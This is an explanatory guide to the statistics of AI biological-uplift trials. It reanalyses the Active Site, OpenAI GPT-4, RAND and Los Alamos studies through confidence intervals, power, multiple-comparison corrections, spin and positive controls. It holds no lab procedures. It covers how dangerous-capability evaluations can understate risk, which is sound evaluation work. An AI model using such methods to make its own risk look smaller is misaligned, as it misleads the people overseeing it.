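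They used Newcombe's method, which starts with a separate range for each group. The internet group had five successes out of 76, which is compatible with a true rate between 2.8% and 14.5%. The AI group had four out of 77, which is compatible with a true rate between 2.0% and 12.6%. The AI group's true rate could therefore be 7.4 points above its estimate, and the internet group's could be 3.7 points below its own. Both are unlikely to be that far off at once, so the method squares the two numbers, adds the squares and takes the square root, which gives 8.3. Adding 8.3 to the observed difference of −1.4 gives 6.9, the upper end of the range for the difference. The same steps in the other direction give the lower end.

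Among beginners like these, the data are compatible with AI causing anywhere from ten fewer to seven more successes per hundred people. The table compares four possible effects with both intervals.

| Possible effect | Internet only | Internet and AI | Gain in points | Inside −9.9 to 6.9? | Ratio | Inside 0.24 to 2.62? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling of the observed rate | 6.6% | 13.2% | 6.6 | Yes | 2.0 | Yes |
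| 15 points on top of the observed rate | 6.6% | 21.6% | 15 | No | 3.3 | No |
| What forecasters expected | 12% | 27% | 15 | No | 2.25 | Yes |
| What the researchers assumed in planning | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | No | 2.15 | Yes |

The trial rules out a 15-point gain in the success rate but does not rule out a doubling. Only 6.6% of people succeed without AI, so doubling that rate would add less than 7 points.

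The third row is the most likely to cause an argument. Its forecasts come from a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which surveyed subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They expected AI to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, which the trial rules out, and to multiply it by 2.25, which the trial does not rule out. Commentators could therefore disagree about whether the trial refuted the forecasters without misreading the numbers.

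Which scale to use depends on the question. An official who wants to know how many more people might succeed needs the difference in percentage points, multiplied by the number of people likely to try. But the 7-point limit applies only at the success rate without AI seen in this trial. With more time or experience, perhaps 30% of people would succeed without AI, and a doubling would then add 30 points. The trial does not rule that out, so the statement "the trial excludes a 15-point gain" should always include "for beginners, in eight weeks, with the models of mid-2025".

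The rate at which beginners finished without AI may be the more useful finding. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, calls the result "very informative", partly because experts had disagreed about this rate. The internet group's range of 2.8% to 14.5% includes the forecasters' 12% and excludes the 18.8% that the researchers had assumed. The trial paper more cautiously describes the result as less informative because so few people finished in either group. Both descriptions can be right if "informative" refers to particular effects. The main result is an informative null for an official who would act only on a gain of 15 points, but an inconclusive null for one who would act on a doubling.

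### The individual tasks

More people succeeded at single tasks than at the whole core sequence, so the trial could measure effects on single tasks more precisely relative to the starting rate.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
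| Keeping cells alive | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial rules out different effects for different tasks. It rules out a doubling in the share of participants who kept their cells alive, but not a gain of 28 percentage points. It rules out a 15-point gain in the share who succeeded at measuring RNA, but not a fourfold increase. This is because the starting rates differ. In the internet group, 55% kept their cells alive, so that share could not have doubled. An official who sees only a ratio or only a difference should ask for the other.

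The cell task came closest to significance, with a P value of 0.059. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average, with an interval of one to eleven days. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, with a P value of 0.025. That result deserves less weight than a significant main outcome because it comes from one of several tasks and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons. It also excludes people who dropped out, who may have differed between the groups.

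### Intermediate steps and the pooled estimate

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps, and the exception was the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site gives the figure as 16 of 17, apparently counting only the three core tasks.)

Twenty-one out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds because the steps are not separate pieces of evidence. Nobody can finish the fourth step of a task without finishing the third, so a group that leads at the start of a task tends to stay ahead. A statistical model that treated each person's furthest step as a single result gave a less dramatic result, with a probability between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Those are probabilities of any benefit, however small.

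The last approach was to combine the five tasks in one Bayesian model. It allowed for differences in skill between participants and let the results of each task inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result's interval also ends at 2.62, which seems to be a coincidence.)

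For the core sequence, the model gave a ratio of 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The model's estimate is higher because it uses hundreds of attempts at single tasks, in most of which the AI group did better, as well as the nine completed sequences. This requires assuming that AI has similar effects on different tasks. The researchers also added this analysis after seeing the results, although other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

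Pooling raises the lower end of the range from 0.24 to 0.69, so a reader who accepts the model can stop worrying that AI makes beginners much worse. It lowers the upper end only from 2.62 to 2.35, so the null result is still inconclusive for anyone concerned that AI might double a beginner's chance of success.

The two kinds of range are easy to mix up. The plain-language account gives success rates of 5% and 7%, then a best estimate of uplift between 0.69 and 2.4. Those limits come from the model, not from the two percentages. A careful journalist who tried to recalculate the interval from the percentages would get a much wider one and might suspect an error. It helps to check which outcome an interval describes and whether it comes from the raw counts or from a model.

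### Planned power and what low completion did to it

The researchers planned for a 90% chance of a significant result. They calculated that this would take about 75 people in each group, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence.

The tasks were much harder for beginners than the researchers had expected. They had assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would assemble the DNA and 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did. The plan implied about 45 completed sequences across the two groups, and there were nine. When the outcome is success or failure and success is rare, a trial's precision depends mostly on the number of successes, so the 153 participants gave much less information than they would have at the expected rates.

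*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* includes a new power calculation based on the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%. It expresses effects as odds ratios, which compare the odds of success in two groups. The odds are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. From a rate of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 2 corresponds to a success rate of 12.3%, and an odds ratio of 3 to a rate of 17.4%. The estimated power is about 36% for the first effect and 73% for the second. If the models had doubled the odds, nearly two out of three such trials would have ended with "no significant difference".

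The planning assumption of 18.8% against 40.4% is an odds ratio of about 2.9. For an effect of roughly that relative size, the fall in the starting rate alone cut the power from 90% to a little over 70%. The trial had little chance of detecting a smaller effect. A standard formula suggests that detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 80% power, using the same one-sided test, would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

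### Power calculated from the observed effect

Some researchers instead respond to a null result by calculating their study's power to detect the difference they observed, assuming that difference is the true effect. This is usually called observed power, and it adds no information beyond the P value.

A result with a P value of exactly 0.05, the cut-off for significance, has an observed power of about 50%. This is because observed power assumes that the true effect equals the observed one, in which case about half of all repeat studies would find a larger effect and reach significance. Observed power falls as the P value rises. In an ordinary two-sided test, a P value of 0.20 always gives an observed power of about 25%, and a P value of 0.50 gives about 10%, whatever the study was about and however many people took part.

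Every non-significant result has an observed power below about half. A team that writes "our result was not significant, but our observed power was only 25%" has stated the same fact twice. Even an enormous trial of a useless drug would usually have low observed power. In the Active Site trial, where the AI group did slightly worse, the observed power to show that AI helped would be about 2%. An official could not use that number to judge whether the trial was too small to detect a doubling.

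The researchers' figures of 36% and 73% differ from power calculated for the observed effect, even though their paper calls them "post-hoc" because they came after the results. The researchers took the starting rate from the data but chose the effects, odds ratios of 2 and 3, without regard to the difference they had found. A reader who meets a power figure in a report should therefore check which effect it was calculated for. The figure is useful if someone would care about that effect, but it can be ignored if the effect is simply the one the study found.

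Once the results are in, the interval is more useful than even a proper power calculation. Power describes what a trial would tend to find over many repetitions, while the interval is calculated from what it did find. An odds ratio of 3 implies a risk ratio of about 2.65, which is just outside the interval. An official looking only at the power calculation might still think such an effect plausible, because with 73% power the trial would have missed it about a quarter of the time. The power calculation helps explain why this null result is unsurprising, but an official needs the interval to see which effects remain plausible.

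### When nobody succeeds

A result of "0 out of 15" looks like proof that nobody can succeed, and often comes with no interval.

The **rule of three** gives a quick upper limit. If nobody succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*, with 95% confidence. The reasoning is short. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, because at any higher rate a complete run of failures would be rarer still. For small values of *p*, this happens when *n* times *p* is almost exactly 3. (For the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, the number is about 3.7 instead of 3.)

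*Confidence intervals can be helpful* (Campbell, 1994) discusses a study in which patients whose head and neck cancer had come back received interleukin-2, a drug that stimulates the immune system. Four of the 16 patients on a low dose responded, and none of the 15 on a high dose did. The study's title stated that tumours regressed with a low dose but not with a high one.

By the rule of three, the response rate on the high dose could have been as high as 3 divided by 15, or 20%. The exact calculation gives 18%, because the rule slightly overstates the limit in small groups. The low dose's four responses out of 16 are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 52%. Newcombe's method puts the advantage of the low dose between roughly zero and 50 percentage points. The low dose may well have been better, but the trial could not show that the high dose did nothing. Cancer papers at the time often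 omitted the intervals readers needed to check this. A survey that Campbell cites found one for the response rate in only 27 of 81 papers.

The rule matters for uplift studies because hands-on laboratory studies before the Active Site trial were pilots with ten people or fewer. If ten beginners try a dangerous task with an AI model and all fail, the true success rate for people like them could still be as high as about 26%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, about 300 people would have to try and all fail.

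## Checking how the analysis produced the null

A result can also be "not significant" because of how the researchers chose to analyse it, and they may mention that choice only in a footnote or an appendix. In an early study by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, access to the company's model made no significant difference to anything in one analysis, but significantly improved people's answers in another analysis of the same participants and scores.

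### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an uplift study of GPT-4, then the company's leading model. GPT-4 is long obsolete, so the study now matters mainly for its analysis.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of the biologists and half of the students to use the internet alone, and the rest to use the internet and GPT-4, which made four groups of 25. The biologists with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version.

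All participants wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Experts scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation on a 10-point scale, without knowing who had used the model. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how hard they found it.

With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among the experts and 0.41 points higher among the students. After OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI summarized the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. A forum post about the study went further, with a title that began *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*.

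However, according to a footnote to the accuracy result, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had assessed only total accuracy and therefore had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The footnote gives no P value and does not specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both.

### What the correction does

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If a model has no effect on anything and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *k* tests at a threshold of 0.05 is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This is 64% for 20 tests, as mentioned earlier, and 92% for 50 tests, which produce 2.5 false alarms on average. *Multiple significance tests* (1995), a note in the *British Medical Journal*, therefore warns readers not to make much of a single significant result among many non-significant ones.

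The **Bonferroni correction** deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. *Etymologia* (2015), a short explainer, gives an example with five comparisons, where the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.01. With 50 comparisons it falls to 0.001, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to just under 5%.

OpenAI compared averages for five measures on five tasks in each of two groups, experts and students. That makes 50 comparisons, so its significance threshold was presumably 0.05 divided by 50, or 0.001. But OpenAI does not state the number it divided by. If it treated the experts and the students as separate studies, it would have divided by 25, for a threshold of 0.002.

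The correction also makes a study more likely to miss real effects. When a study compares 25 people with 25, the observed difference has to be about 0.47 standard deviations to pass a one-sided threshold of 0.05, and about 0.92 to pass a threshold of 0.001. (The standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person.) If a model raised scores by 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists conventionally call a large effect, the study would have about an 87% chance of detecting it at the 0.05 threshold and a 34% chance at 0.001. OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects and attributed this to the number of participants, but if the threshold was 0.001, the correction was also a large part of the reason.

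Bonferroni is often stricter than necessary because it allows for the worst case, in which the false alarms never coincide. In OpenAI's study the same people produced all the scores, and someone who writes an accurate answer probably also writes a fairly complete one. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US medicines regulator's guidance for drug companies, notes that false alarms may accumulate more slowly when outcomes are correlated like this.

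The guidance also describes the Holm procedure, which gives the same protection as Bonferroni and finds more real effects. The analyst compares the smallest P value with the threshold divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the threshold divided by one fewer, and so on until a result fails. Holm would not have changed OpenAI's verdict, because its first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so if no result passes Bonferroni, none passes Holm.

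### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have corrected for multiple comparisons at all. In his view, the correction is for studies in which researchers try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one worked. OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate, and that question needed one test. Marcus guessed that the mistake was inadvertent, but he thought it had led OpenAI to understate a danger.

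Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objected to routine correction because the method tests whether all effects are zero at once, which researchers rarely want to know. It also makes the meaning of one finding depend on how many other tests the team ran. If OpenAI had not recorded time and difficulty, it would have had 30 comparisons and a threshold of about 0.0017, so a P value of 0.0015 for accuracy would have been significant instead of not significant.

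*Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) gives a more precise rule. Researchers need to correct for multiple tests when they would take a significant result on any one of them as support for a single overall claim. If they draw a separate conclusion from each test, the false-alarm rate for each conclusion is still 5%, however many tests they run.

Researchers often ignore this distinction. Rubin cites a review of 109 articles from two psychology journals in which researchers had used corrections. In every article, they had interpreted each test separately. One of Rubin's own examples is an experiment that tested whether students learn more by mixing topics than by studying them one at a time. Students who mixed topics did learn more, with a P value of 0.048, but the researchers had halved their threshold to 0.025 because they were testing two outcomes, so they reported no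 significant difference. In another example, the lead author told Rubin that the team had added the correction because a peer reviewer asked for it. A minister reading either conclusion would not know that it depended on a correction.

By Rubin's rule, whether OpenAI needed to correct for multiple comparisons depends on what would have counted as a warning. OpenAI wanted the study to lead to a "tripwire" for dangerous models. If any one of the 50 differences could have set it off, a harmless model would have set it off up to 92% of the time without a correction. If OpenAI had named total accuracy in advance as the only trigger, it would have needed no correction. The FDA likewise holds that a single planned main outcome in a drug trial raises no multiple-comparisons problem, even if it is an average of several scores.

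OpenAI's write-up does not name a main outcome or mention an analysis plan fixed in advance. This weakens Marcus's case as well as OpenAI's. A total chosen after seeing the results is one choice among several, even if Marcus is probably right that total accuracy was the natural one and that an official asking beforehand for a single number would probably have requested it. OpenAI could have totalled any of its five measures for either group, which makes ten totals. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Correcting for ten tests would lower the threshold to 0.005, and the footnote gives no P value, so readers can't tell whether total accuracy would have met it.

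Drug regulators are wary of such rescues for the same reason. In a draft of its guidance, quoted by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the FDA said that reanalysing a trial that failed on its planned outcomes may suggest ideas for a new trial. It added that the results are not definitive, because a desire for success can influence which analyses people choose.

Marcus's second argument treated the five tasks as independent, which they were not. Among the experts, more people with GPT-4 than without it reached a high score on each of the five tasks. Five coin tosses all come up tails only once in 32 tries, so he considered even this crude count significant. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, and if the GPT-4 group happened to include a few more of the stronger biologists, it would tend to lead on every task. The count of 21 out of 22 steps in the Active Site trial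 had the same weakness.

The dispute is about whether the gain was statistically significant. The experts' average gain was 0.88 points with or without the Bonferroni correction. OpenAI's text gives no confidence interval for it, but we can estimate a rough one from the footnote. Suppose the footnote refers to the experts, and that total accuracy was significant at a one-sided threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.001. The standard error must then be between about 0.27 and 0.52 points, so the 95% interval would start somewhere between −0.2 and 0.3 and end between 1.4 and 1.9. Whichever side was right about the correction, the data were compatible with almost no benefit and with a gain of well over a point.

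OpenAI's discussion is more cautious than its headline. It concludes that the research version of GPT-4 may have improved experts' access to information about biological threats. It also notes that many statistical methods aim to limit false positives, whereas in judging a model's risk, false negatives are "potentially much more costly". That concern is a reason for caution about dividing the significance threshold by 50. Outside accounts have sometimes overstated the findings. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the results would have been significant without the correction, but the claim in the footnote covers only total accuracy.

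### One expert against four

Averages can hide a few very good answers, which might be the ones that matter. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. On the formulation task, one of the 25 experts with only the internet reached that score, compared with four of the 25 with GPT-4. Marcus wrote that experts were four times more likely to succeed with a language model, and found it shocking that neither OpenAI nor the media had mentioned this.

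The ratio is correct, but it is based on only five people. Fisher's exact test, used earlier on the invented trial, shows how easily chance could produce such a split. Of the 2,118,760 ways to choose five people out of 50, 369,380 include at least four from the GPT-4 group, which gives a one-sided P value of 0.17. If the model were useless, a split at least this favourable would still occur about one time in six.

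The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. In percentage points, the interval runs from 6 fewer experts per hundred reaching the score to 31 more. A fourfold increase is the best single estimate, but the data cannot distinguish it from no effect or from a far larger one. With one high scorer in the internet group, the GPT-4 group would have needed six to pass a one-sided threshold of 0.05, and 11 to pass 0.001. (OpenAI used a similar test, Barnard's, and also found no significant difference.)

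Marcus also chose this task because its ratio was striking, and corrections for multiple tests are meant to guard against that kind of selection. If each of the five tasks had a 17% chance of producing such a split by luck, and the tasks were independent, at least one would do so about 60% of the time. The sensible response to a split of four against one is to run the larger study of experts that Marcus himself recommended, with a single test registered in advance.

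"Succeed" is also a generous word here, since it means scoring 8 or more on a written answer, and OpenAI treated only a 10 as successful completion of the task. The scoring rule may also have hidden differences. Walsh points out that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones, and could score about the same as someone who had found nothing. OpenAI chose this rule because failing at a basic step would prevent success later. But if GPT-4 mostly helped people with the later steps, some of that help would not have shown up in the scores.

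### Making a null sound like a success

Researchers who hoped to find an effect face the opposite temptation. When their main result is not significant, they may draw attention to another result that is. Medical researchers call this **spin** whatever the motive, because an author may sincerely believe in the treatment.

Suppose an AI tutor makes no significant difference to pupils' test scores overall. The team then checks ten groups of pupils, such as boys, girls, older pupils and weaker readers. If the tutor does nothing, each group has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. According to the FDA, ten independent chances of this size give about a 22% chance of at least one false success. If weaker readers show a benefit, the team can report that the tutor "helped weaker readers", and a reader who never hears about the other nine groups has no reason to doubt it.

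In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trials published in December 2006 whose main results were not significant. They found spin in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%) and in 13 titles (18%). In 17 abstracts (24%), the conclusions dealt only with how well the treatment worked. *"Spin" in wound care research*, a later study that used the same method, reports that 68% of these abstracts had spin in at least one part.

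These figures include some of the misreadings described earlier. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* lists the categories that reviewers use. They include shifting attention to subgroups, secondary outcomes or the participants who followed the rules, and treating a non-significant result as proof that two treatments are equivalent. A trial report can therefore count as spin for calling two treatments "equally effective". This may be one reason Hemming and colleagues found so few abstracts that favoured a treatment despite a null result.

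Spin seems to be more common when a trial's main result is non-significant. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, a study of trials in a blood cancer, found spin in 14 of 22 trials with a non-significant main result and in 9 of 46 with a significant one.

Boutron's group then tested whether spin affects readers, in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). They rewrote abstracts of cancer trials that had non-significant main results and spin in the conclusions, to remove the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians, all with experience of running or reviewing trials, to read either the original or the rewritten version and rate how beneficial the treatment would be from 0 to 10. The average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to the ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

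The difference was 0.71 points, with an interval from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect on these expert readers might be considerable or almost nothing. They also rated the trials with spin as less rigorous, so apparently they noticed something was wrong and still thought better of the treatment. The effect may be larger in news coverage, since *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin* found average ratings of 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without for stories about early-stage research.

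All of this evidence comes from medicine, where authors usually hope that a treatment works. A company that tests its own model for dangerous abilities will usually prefer a null, and correcting for many comparisons makes a null more likely. It can measure many things, correct for all of them and report accurately that nothing was significant. Nothing in OpenAI's write-up suggests that the company did this on purpose, and it volunteered the footnote that its critics used against it. An official can't judge motives from a summary, but can use the same few questions to find the problem whichever result the authors wanted.

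### A checklist for the analysis

Someone preparing a briefing can usually answer these from the full report or its registered plan, or by asking the researchers.

- **Which outcome did the researchers name as the main one, and when?** Look for a plan dated before the results. *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board*, advice for authors from a dental journal, recommends exactly one main outcome, chosen in advance.
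- **How many tests did they run, and what threshold did each have to pass?** If nothing was significant "after correction", ask for the uncorrected P values and for the confidence interval of the main result.
- **Were the tests one-sided or two-sided?** When a result points in the expected direction, the one-sided P value is usually half the two-sided one. The usual thresholds in drug trials are 0.05 for two-sided tests and 0.025 for one-sided tests. OpenAI's tests were one-sided, so if it started from 0.05, the total accuracy result in its footnote could have a two-sided P value of nearly 0.10.
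- **Whom did they leave out?** In the Active Site trial, the result for keeping cells alive passed the 0.05 threshold only when the researchers left out people who had missed too many sessions. OpenAI kept people in its GPT-4 groups even if they never used the model. That is a fair test of giving people access, but it may understate how much the model helps those who use it.
- **What did they add after seeing the results?** Extra subgroups, new cut-offs and new totals can all be worth reporting, provided that the briefing labels them as later additions and gives the planned result first.

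## Checking whether the study could have shown an effect

A study with plenty of participants and a sound analysis can still be unable to show an effect. Suppose a school tests a new maths course with an exam so easy that every pupil already gets full marks. Pupils who took the course will do no better than the others, however much they learned. Adding thousands of pupils would narrow the confidence interval around zero, so the result would look like an informative null.

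### Assay sensitivity

This exam lacks what drug regulators call **assay sensitivity**, a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The term appears in E10, a guideline that regulators from the United States, the European Union and Japan agreed on in 2000. The American edition is the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), and the European Medicines Agency's web page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials* still lists the guideline as current.

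If a drug fails to beat a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it does. Finding a difference proves that a trial can detect one, but a null result provides no such proof. According to the FDA, drugs for depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies often fail to beat a placebo in well-run trials, even though many other trials have shown they work. Patients on the placebo tend to improve too, and the drugs' effects are small or variable.

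The most direct evidence of assay sensitivity comes from a **positive control**, an extra group that receives something already known to work. Suppose a trial compares a new antidepressant with both a placebo and an established drug. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial was able to detect a working drug, and the null result is evidence against the new one. If neither beats the placebo, the trial probably could not have detected a working drug. Without the established-drug group, the researchers would have reported "no significant difference" in both cases and could not have known which had occurred.

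The same reasoning applies to testing for harms, which is closer to testing an AI model for dangerous abilities. To show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect, researchers should ordinarily include another drug in the trial that does cause it. Otherwise nobody knows whether the trial would have detected the side effect.

Researchers without a positive control can point to similar past trials that reliably found effects, and show that they ran the new one equally well. The FDA lists things that can hide a real effect, and several have counterparts in uplift studies. Patients may not take the drug, just as participants may hardly open the AI model. Control patients may take another effective medicine, just as people in the internet group may secretly use AI. Patients may also recover without treatment, leaving no room for the drug to help, just as people may manage a task without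 a model.

The FDA also noticed that researchers who hope to find no difference have less reason to run a careful trial than those who hope to find one, because most mistakes make differences harder to see. A developer that wants to release its model has much the same incentive.

### What a positive control would look like for AI

An uplift study could include a third group that can consult an experienced scientist. If that group did no better than the internet group, the task or the scoring could not detect useful help, and a null result for the AI group would mean little. RAND, OpenAI, Los Alamos and Active Site all compared people who had a model with people who did not, and none added a group like this. Adding one would raise the cost, and no rule requires it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes AI evaluation as having virtually no established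 standards of best practice.

The last thing to check is the track record of similar studies, which is better for computer work than for laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study of 57 novices in which those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Gupta and colleagues list that study alongside a controlled trial by Anthropic that found ratios of 2.53 for one model and 1.70 for a weaker one. Studies like these can evidently detect help from a model. The same list includes three laboratory studies, an eight-person trial by Anthropic, a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos and the Active Site trial, and none of them found a clear effect. The models may have given beginners little help in the laboratory, or the trials may have been unable to detect the help they gave, and the track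 record doesn't show which.

### RAND's red-team study

RAND's study, published in January 2024, shows how many explanations a single null result can have. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest describe twelve teams of three researchers who played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and one of two language models from the summer of 2023, which RAND called LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

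Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied each plan's biology score by its security score and took the square root, so that a plan that was strong in one area but unworkable in the other still scored badly.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
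| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, and the four without averaged 3.52. The difference of −0.22 was about half its standard error (t = −0.49, P = 0.64). RAND concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models as assistive tools.

Mouton and colleagues did not report a confidence interval, so the 95% intervals here are calculated from the twelve scores. Welch's t-test, a standard method that reproduces their t and P values, gives an interval for the difference of −1.25 to 0.80. The interval is −1.8 to 2.0 for LLM A alone and −1.6 to 0.5 for LLM B alone. Comparing the teams within each scenario, which may be fairer because some scenarios were harder than others, gives −1.4 to 1.0 for the two models together.

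On RAND's scale, a plan scoring 1 to 3 was untenable, 4 to 6 problematic, and 7 to 9 satisfactory. A gain of 0.8 points would lift the average plan from 3.5 to 4.3, and a gain of 2 points from LLM A would lift it to about 5.5. Making a typical team's plan satisfactory would have taken a gain of about 3.5 points, so the result is informative about whether these models did that. It is inconclusive about whether LLM A made bad plans noticeably less bad.

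RAND's statement that its sample could have detected a difference of about 1 point is optimistic. With twelve teams whose scores varied this much, a true difference of 1 point would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. The true difference would have had to be about 1.4 points to have an 80% chance of reaching significance.

### Whether RAND's exercise could have registered help

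These intervals are reliable only if the exercise was a fair test of the models, and Mouton and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that it was. The participants might not have known enough to imitate real attackers, or the design might have prevented anyone from producing a viable plan. The researchers acknowledged that either problem could lead to a null result even if the models posed a threat.

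LLM A often refused to answer. Most teams that had it complained about this, and one said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". To the extent that teams did this, RAND was comparing two groups that were both just using the internet. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check what it told them, and some thought it slowed them down.

Scores also varied much more between teams than between the groups. RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds to the third scenario, so three teams there had LLM B. The team with little experience of biology or language models scored 1.25, the ordinary team 3.24, and the team of language-model specialists 5.24, a range of about four points with the same scenario and model. The specialists' score was probably too high, because only four experts assessed their plan and it did not go through a formal discussion, which had lowered the other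 scores by more than half a point on average. RAND's reading of the chat logs suggested that the specialists did well because they read the scientific literature carefully, not because of the model.

With only four internet-only teams, one unusual team can change the result. In the fourth scenario, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise, and it scored lowest of the four. Excluding that scenario widens the internet-only teams' lead from 0.22 to 0.57 points.

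The extra teams offer a little reassurance about the scoring. Both inexperienced teams scored near the bottom, so the experts' scores apparently reflected differences in skill. But RAND did not choose the extra teams at random, and they are a poor substitute for a positive control.

RAND had other support for its conclusion. No team's plan was rated satisfactory, whether or not the team had a model. The researchers also read the chat logs and found nothing that gave the teams with a model a meaningful advantage. They judged that the most troubling answers generally repeated material already available online.

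No team produced a satisfactory plan, which is evidence that the task was hard. We can learn little from this about what the models added, because the internet-only teams failed too. The sample was also small. If none of eight teams with a model produces a satisfactory plan, the true success rate for such teams could still be as high as about 31%.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking of any AI safety evaluation what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. RAND measured how experts rated plans by stand-in attackers who used two restricted models from 2023. Those ratings support the statement, near the end of the report, that the researchers did not identify any substantial advantage from the models. The claim about the capability frontier goes further, and it rests more on the chat logs than on the comparison of scores. Mouton and colleagues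 wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", but an official who saw only the first key finding would not have known that.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

The school exam at the start of this section had a **ceiling effect**, because people did so well without help that they had no room to improve. In a **floor effect**, the task is so hard that hardly anyone succeeds even with help.

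*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein over about three days. All ten had internet access, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. The P value for that difference is 0.52. With one success in the group without AI, the result would have been significant only if all five people with AI had succeeded.

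Everyone who failed could try again, and by the end four people with AI and three without had completed the steps. At that point no result could have been significant. Even if all five people with AI had succeeded, the P value would have been 0.44, because three of the five in the internet group had managed it. (A final chemical test confirmed the protein for only three people with AI and two without.)

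Specialists also helped participants who got stuck. This was sensible in a pilot meant to find problems, but it probably narrowed the difference between the groups, since people without AI could get some of the help a model might have given them. The researchers said that the task had "low resolving power" and that their results were consistent with uplift. Both statements are fair, but the results are also consistent with no uplift.

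They recommended that future studies use a task that almost nobody in the internet group can complete, which can make a study very sensitive. In a trial with about 75 people per group, six successes with AI would be statistically significant if nobody succeeded without it. But this works only if the model helps enough for some people to succeed. Active Site explains that success rates in its trial were close to zero because people had to succeed at three separate tasks.

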